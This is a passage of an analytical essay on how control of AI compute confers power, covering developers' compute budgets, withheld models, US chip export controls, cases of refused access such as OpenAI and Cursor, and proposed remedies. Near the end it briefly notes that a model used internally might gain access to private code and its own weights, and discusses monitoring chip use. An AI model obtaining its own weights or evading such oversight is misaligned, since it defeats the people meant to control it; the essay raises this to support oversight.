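OpenAI then restricted its internal experiments, and further restrictions on Astra followed on 7 August. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2 percent, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent. The increase made up for about 85 percent of the fall, which means that

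0.85 × 0.592 × Astra's chips = 0.172 × other models' chips

Other models must have had about 2.9 times as many chips as Astra before the change, so Astra had about a quarter of the total. The total fell by only about 2 percent, as the allocation rule suggests. A limit on one powerful model may therefore do little to slow its owner's other research.

### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments that helped it develop later models. According to Longterm Wiki, the company spent about $7 billion on compute that year, with $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to running models. The final training of released models cost about $500 million, or 7 percent of the total.

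Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed similar information when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. The table comes from Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Developer | Period | Spending on research and development compute | Part spent on final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
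| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Epoch AI took total spending from press reports for OpenAI and from share-sale documents for the others. For the Chinese companies, it worked out the cost of final training from the number of operations each model needed:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 10²⁴ operations on the chips Epoch AI assumed would take about 1.1 million chip-hours at 25 percent utilisation and cost about $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. Real utilisation and prices vary, so the shares are uncertain. They are also shares of spending rather than of calculations, and chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

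The estimate for OpenAI is hard to reconcile with Dean's forecast, which starts with the leading company using 40 percent of its compute for training runs and 4 percent for research experiments in 2024. Part of the gap may come from how he and Epoch AI classify the work, because training an unreleased model could count as either a training run or an experiment. But OpenAI probably used much more compute for exploration than Dean assumed.

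The share of compute going to customers has also grown since then. Running models took about 29 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and roughly half of its compute in 2025. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest a rise, whereas Dean forecast that the leading company would give customers only 13 percent by late 2027.

A company with a large research budget uses much of its compute for work that outsiders never see, even if its products are popular. Rivals may still benefit from this work. If they learn which ideas succeeded, they can skip many of the failed experiments and spend a larger share of their budget on final training. MiniMax's relatively high share fits this explanation, but Z.ai's does not, and MiniMax's falls to 12.2 percent without its video models. These figures therefore provide little evidence of how much followers save.

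### The pull to sell

Keeping a model private becomes more expensive as computing bills grow. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 23 times what it spent in all of 2023. Epoch AI reports that in 2025, even the company's optimistic projections showed a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion. A company in this position has to sell its AI or convince investors that it soon will.

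When OpenAI gave Astra to Daybreak's members first, other users complained about the short delay and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. Fortune reported that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a financial reason to offer the restricted functions to more customers.

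Selling access to AI systems leaves fewer chips for research in the short run. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in April 2026 that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, despite record investment. But customers who are turned away can pay a competitor instead.

Competition from open models adds to the pressure. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months in October. These comparisons can include a model only after someone outside the company has tested it, so the time a company keeps a model secret adds to the lag.

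| Model | Earliest known restricted use | Similar model available to the public | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | By April 2026 | June 2026 (Fable 5) | About two months |
| GPT-6 Astra | By late July 2026 | September 2026 | More than a month |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | By 1 September 2026 | None by 29 November 2026 | At least three months |

If a developer keeps a model private for three months and open models match it four months after its release, the developer has a seven-month lead over anyone who relies on open models. Its lead over a competitor with its own closed models could be much shorter. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months.

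Selling a model also exposes it to distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to distill it. OpenAI strengthened its protections against distillation in GPT-6.2, according to its safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Such protections let a company sell its AI while giving away less of its lead.

So far, companies' incentive to sell AI has extended even to systems useful for AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a rating of High for its ability to help improve AI systems. A company determined to keep the tools for advancing AI to itself would probably not have sold it to competitors' engineers. However, in September OpenAI described its mathematics model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and it still had not released the mathematics model when GPT-6.2 Astra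 went on sale.

### Caution, scarcity and secrecy

Moravec was largely right about the first uses of withheld AI systems. Developers gave these models to security specialists, mathematicians and their own researchers before they gave the public anything comparable. But they did so mainly for a different reason. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted cyber functions because they feared misuse, and kept restricting them after prices fell. If fear of misuse is the main motive, more chips would not end the restrictions.

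Their choices also did little to protect ordinary workers. A version of Mythos Preview that could do office work reached the public within about two months, whereas the delay in Moravec's model lasts years. A company that kept its best systems private for several years would be a better test of his argument, but there is no known example.

The early tasks were narrow but could still extend a lead. Someone who can find flaws in every major operating system might break into a rival's data centre, and someone with better AI researchers might build the next model first. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI used a withheld model to attack a rival or gain control over a government. There is also no evidence yet that AI research has made either company's lead grow without limit.

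Most of what is known comes from the companies themselves. Software maintainers can confirm that a flaw existed, and mathematicians can examine a published proof, but outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's claim that Claude leads 26 percent of its research. Both companies also had good reasons to publicise these achievements, whereas an organisation that used AI for spying or to prepare a coup would try to hide it.

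The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes may have used between 0.5 and 5 percent of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of that total could be wrong by more than 25 percent in either direction, so estimates of computing power would probably not reveal a secret project of the same size.

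## What happens when access is refused

An owner of compute can gain power by using it or by threatening to stop supplying people who depend on it. Refusals are easier to observe than secret use, which leaves few traces, because customers who lose access usually complain. Since 2022 there have been enough public cases to compare who refused access, what the other side did instead and who got their way.

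### How refusal works

Economists use the word foreclosure for a company's use of an input it controls to shut rivals out of the market that needs it. Akimitsu applies the idea to AI and cites research on a version for states. A government with authority over a central point in a network can cut off its adversaries there, and can also watch what passes through. How much the refusal hurts depends on what the customer can use instead:

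loss from refusal = value of the service − value of the best substitute

A supplier that refuses access also loses, because it gives up sales and may frighten its other customers. A threat to refuse is therefore most useful when the customer would lose far more than the supplier.

Sastry and colleagues gave the first full account of how governments could use this power over AI. Because large groups of chips are hard to hide and easy to count, officials could keep an international register of who has them and steer supply towards some projects and away from others. Training a large model takes thousands of chips exchanging data quickly, so officials could enforce a rule by requiring chipmakers to limit the speed of that exchange. They could also enforce rules remotely, through controls built into the hardware.

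Withholding chips is much better at stopping people from training a model than from using one. A single copy runs on relatively little hardware, and someone who has downloaded or stolen a model can run it without anyone's permission. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers has more control over its use, because it can close a customer's account.

Sastry and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could centralise power. A government could use the register and remote controls meant for stopping reckless projects to stop a political opponent's project as well. They suggest exempting small-scale computing, reviewing the controls periodically and giving those affected procedural protection. Several of the lead authors worked at OpenAI. The group disagreed about which of its proposals would be desirable.

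### American chips and China

The American export controls that began in October 2022 are the largest test of refusing access to computing power. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs them, says they aim to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips that matter for military advantage.

The US government has since changed its policy several times on how much access to refuse. In April 2025 it halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and three months later it allowed them again (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). It then allowed sales of the much better H200 in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue, according to *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion column in The Business Times.

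Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* cites a Reuters report that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent received approval to buy more than 400,000 H200s. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the order would have added 40 percent to the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies officially owned. The New York Times found an empty building at the address of another approved buyer. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

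Few of Nvidia's H200 chips seem to have reached China. In July 2026, Kessler told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by December Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China under licence, though it made $2.4 billion in three months from less advanced chips sold to the region.

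Chinese companies turned to data centres abroad, where they could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They now also need one to send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with some exceptions, and to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries.

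The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so

12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 760 H100s

At 25 percent utilisation, 760 H100s would take about two months to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations. A run on the scale of GPT-4, roughly 20 times as large, would take more than three years. Customers can't avoid the limit by dividing one job among several sites, because the rule counts linked data centres as one. But copies of a finished model don't have to be linked, so a Chinese company might still be able to run them across many small, separate data centres.

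According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule makes exporters do much of the checking. They must find out how a data centre vets its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the government presumes that the exporter knew about the restricted use. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content. It also affects friendly countries, since chip designers based in Israel need individual approval before certain factories can hand over their advanced chips without a licence.

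Congress may go further. In early December, its leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence package, which had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over chip exports, the Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track their chips' locations, and the Match Act would press allies to restrict the sale and maintenance of chipmaking machines in China. A fourth bill, described in The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, would let the Commerce Department regulate chip rentals.

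Maintenance matters because machines already in China eventually break down. According to *Computational Power and AI*, an AI Now Institute analysis (Vipra and Myers West, 2023), ASML needed the Dutch government's permission at the time to repair certain equipment there or supply spare parts. A seller can therefore retain some power over a machine after the sale.

So far, the controls have left China with a small share of the world's AI chips, but its developers' models are only months behind the best. Those developers have had some help from banned chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that four Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are banned. On 1 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, accepted under oath that some chips had been diverted to China, but denied that the company had knowingly sold restricted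 chips to anyone it expected to divert them.

The best argument against the controls is that they guarantee Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, a home market without its strongest competitor. Huawei can use the sales to improve its chips and then compete abroad. Huang makes this argument. His company would profit from the sales it now can't make, but the argument could still be right. The controls may give the United States more power over China's AI for a few years and less afterwards.

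### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a programming tool that lets its users choose among AI models from different companies. In August 2026, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker. SpaceX also owns the AI developer xAI, so one of OpenAI's customers now belonged to a competitor.

On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new models before then. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI argued that it couldn't trust SpaceX to respect its terms. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had admitted in court that xAI distilled OpenAI's models.

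The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) reported that Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said he had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of users' traffic. If traffic is a fair measure of value, and those users had switched to models 90 percent as useful to them, Cursor would have lost 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5 percent, of its usefulness. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reported that a co-founder of Anthropic promised to keep adding computing power for Cursor's users.

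OpenAI did not carry out its threat. When the 12 November deadline came, OpenAI extended it, and on 2 December it signed a new agreement covering all its GPT-6 models, including Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement strengthens the rules on how SpaceX may use the models and their output (Grok Build is Cursor's new name). OpenAI may therefore have won the protection it wanted, but neither company has published the terms.

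OpenAI hasn't explained its change of mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses from the technology site TechCrunch. OpenAI may have wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public, and SpaceX may hope to rent OpenAI space in its data centres, as it already does to Anthropic. If the second guess is right, each side controlled something the other wanted, since OpenAI had the better-known models and SpaceX had chips.

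### Microsoft's cut-offs in 2025

Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest oil refineries and is partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. In July 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara, and a few days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. Indian law didn't require the suspension, and Nayara had paid for the services. Nayara moved its email to an Indian provider and sued Microsoft in Delhi. Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them.

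The second case involved Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. In August 2025, the Guardian and its partners reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and in September disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services, because the company's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. By then, the Guardian reported, the unit had moved the data and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud, so Microsoft's refusal probably didn't end the surveillance.

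*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) suggests that refusing access threatens people's rights most when the service is important and hard to replace, the provider decides in secret, and nobody can effectively review the decision. Nayara depended on its email, but it could find another provider and go to court. A small company that had built its whole product on one AI model might not be able to do either in time.

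### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the US defence department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, which had a contract worth up to $200 million, insisted on excluding the mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. The department replied that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces used its product.

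Defence secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk or to compel it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies to serve national defence. When Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, giving some of them up to six months to switch, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. The same day, OpenAI agreed to supply the department's classified networks.

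Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

Anthropic kept its conditions but couldn't stop the department from finding another supplier. The department could punish Anthropic, but it needed months to replace a model it relied on and had to defend the punishment in court. The two threats also contradicted each other, because the first implied that Claude was essential to national defence and the second that it was a danger.

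### What substitutes change

| Who refused | Who faced refusal | Substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Chinese AI companies | Rented, smuggled and Chinese-made chips | Less compute, but competitive models |
| OpenAI | Cursor | Models from other developers | New agreement before any cut-off |
| Microsoft | Nayara Energy | An Indian email provider | Service restored in about a week |
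| Microsoft | Unit 8200 | Reportedly Amazon's cloud | Some services ended |
| Anthropic | US defence department | OpenAI's models | Conditions kept, government business at risk |

None of these refusals gave the supplier general control over the other side. The companies had competitors willing to take their customers, and Microsoft and OpenAI soon restored or extended service to customers they had wanted to drop. China had more trouble finding substitutes because the United States could also restrict what foreign factories and data centres did with American technology.

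These cases may still make refusal look weaker than it is. A customer that gives in to a private threat has no reason to publicise it, and one that expects a threat may avoid offending its supplier. All five disputes also concerned services with fairly close substitutes. If one company had an AI system far better than any other, a customer refused access would lose nearly the full value of using it.

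### Who commands the owner

Microsoft's decision about Nayara followed European sanctions, so it is evidence of the European Union's power at least as much as of Microsoft's. Governments can often make a company refuse a customer, and they can also withhold things the company needs.

Nvidia designs the most sought-after chips in the world, but it couldn't send H200s to China without a licence. Chips also need electricity to run. Marciniak reports that Ireland adopted a new policy for connecting data centres to the grid because their growing demand was straining it. Texas went further in August 2026 and halted grid connections. An official who has no chips can therefore decide whether a company's next data centre opens.

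Governments can also investigate. Huang faced nearly 12 hours of closed-door questioning about diverted chips, followed by a televised Senate hearing. The day before the first session, Nvidia, which had resisted tighter controls for years, announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its chip-tracking technology. The Chip Security Act would impose a similar requirement.

The strongest measure is requisition, which means taking over a company's property or output. Courts may limit it. In 1952, President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled two months later that he had no authority to do so. A government that seized a data centre would also need people to run it. Engineers might refuse, as Google employees did when they protested against Project Maven, a military AI contract that Google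 then gave up. The government would depend less on engineers if AI could operate the data centre.

Companies influence governments too. Senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to defeat his 2025 bill, which would have given American buyers first claim on the company's chips. Congress dropped the bill from that year's defence package. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives companies the means to gain political power and a reason to want it. They can then use that political power to protect their market power.

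A year later, Nvidia couldn't keep three stricter bills out of the package. Its wealth and share of the chip market had hardly changed, but many legislators had turned against it. Its influence had depended on politicians who could withdraw their support, and an actor with decisive power would not need that support.

This power is also divided within the government. The Commerce Department can allow or block chip exports without asking Congress. The White House has used this authority in bargaining, and the AI Overwatch Act would take some of it away. A president who could also command the data centres without needing Congress, the courts or willing engineers would be far more powerful than any company in these disputes.

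So compute seems to give its owner power mainly over customers and smaller rivals. The owner can resist its home government only while the law protects it or the government needs it. This protection is valuable if a president wants to use the chips unlawfully, but it is dangerous if the owner wants to do so.

### Proposed remedies

OpenAI's Sam Altman warned in an August 2026 interview that a few companies or people might end up controlling AI. He thought this could happen because people frightened of the technology might give up "a lot of liberty for safety". *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) interprets this as a criticism of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours stronger regulation. Altman has an obvious interest in the matter, since stricter rules could restrict OpenAI. His company also keeps its best models closed, and five days after the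 interview it told SpaceX that it would cut off Cursor's access. His warning could still be correct, but it doesn't settle who should hold the power instead.

One proposal is to use antitrust law to block mergers or break up the largest companies. It worked against Standard Oil, and it could separate a cloud business from the AI laboratory that competes with its customers. The most serious objection, raised by Akimitsu, is that foreign companies or states control the most concentrated parts of the supply chain, such as advanced packaging, lithography and gallium, which puts them beyond the reach of American competition authorities. Breaking up Google, for example, would not reduce the dominance of TSMC or ASML.

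Governments could instead require cloud companies and developers to serve all customers on equal terms, as many did with railways and telephone networks. Vipra and Myers West mention such non-discrimination rules as a past remedy for monopoly power over essential infrastructure. Such a rule might have protected Cursor. But most people want developers to refuse someone who is planning a cyberattack, so the law would need exceptions, and whoever interpreted them would decide who gets access. Equal terms also wouldn't fix a shortage of chips.

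Public computing would give universities and small companies an alternative to the large providers, but Vipra and Myers West doubt that it would change who holds power. The first plan for an American national AI research resource would have amounted to one or a few contracts with the large cloud companies, so public money would have gone to the firms it was supposed to counterbalance. Publicly owned chips would avoid this, but governments have spent too little to compete. When Britain announced £100 million for computing power, Amazon was planning to invest $35 billion in data centres in Virginia alone. A smaller public facility could still let researchers test companies' claims, which Marciniak considers one of its main purposes.

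Several countries could also pool their chips in a joint AI "megaproject", one of the options Sastry and colleagues list. It could be large enough to match the leading companies, and no member would own the results alone. But if it succeeded, it would create the concentration of computing power that people fear, and the country that hosted the data centres could seize them. Members could spread the chips across several countries and require joint approval for large training runs, but each member might then be able to block the project. A government that expected to win on its own would also have little reason to join.

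The remaining proposal leaves ownership as it is and lets outsiders check how companies use their own AI. It addresses the danger that a company could misuse a model it has never released, which the other proposals mostly miss. Sastry and colleagues point out that some risks may be greater inside a company, where a model might get access to private code and even its own weights. They suggest requiring companies to report large training runs and developing ways to monitor how chips are used without exposing private data.

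Reports of total computing power could miss a small secret project, so inspectors would have to see individual tasks, which would expose trade secrets and perhaps military work. A spy among the inspectors could steal a great deal of this information, and a government that controlled the inspectors could learn how to take over the systems they were meant to watch. Companies might accept inspectors from a court or an independent body more readily than from the executive branch. But the most dangerous user could be the government, and it could keep inspectors out of its data centres by declaring the work secret.
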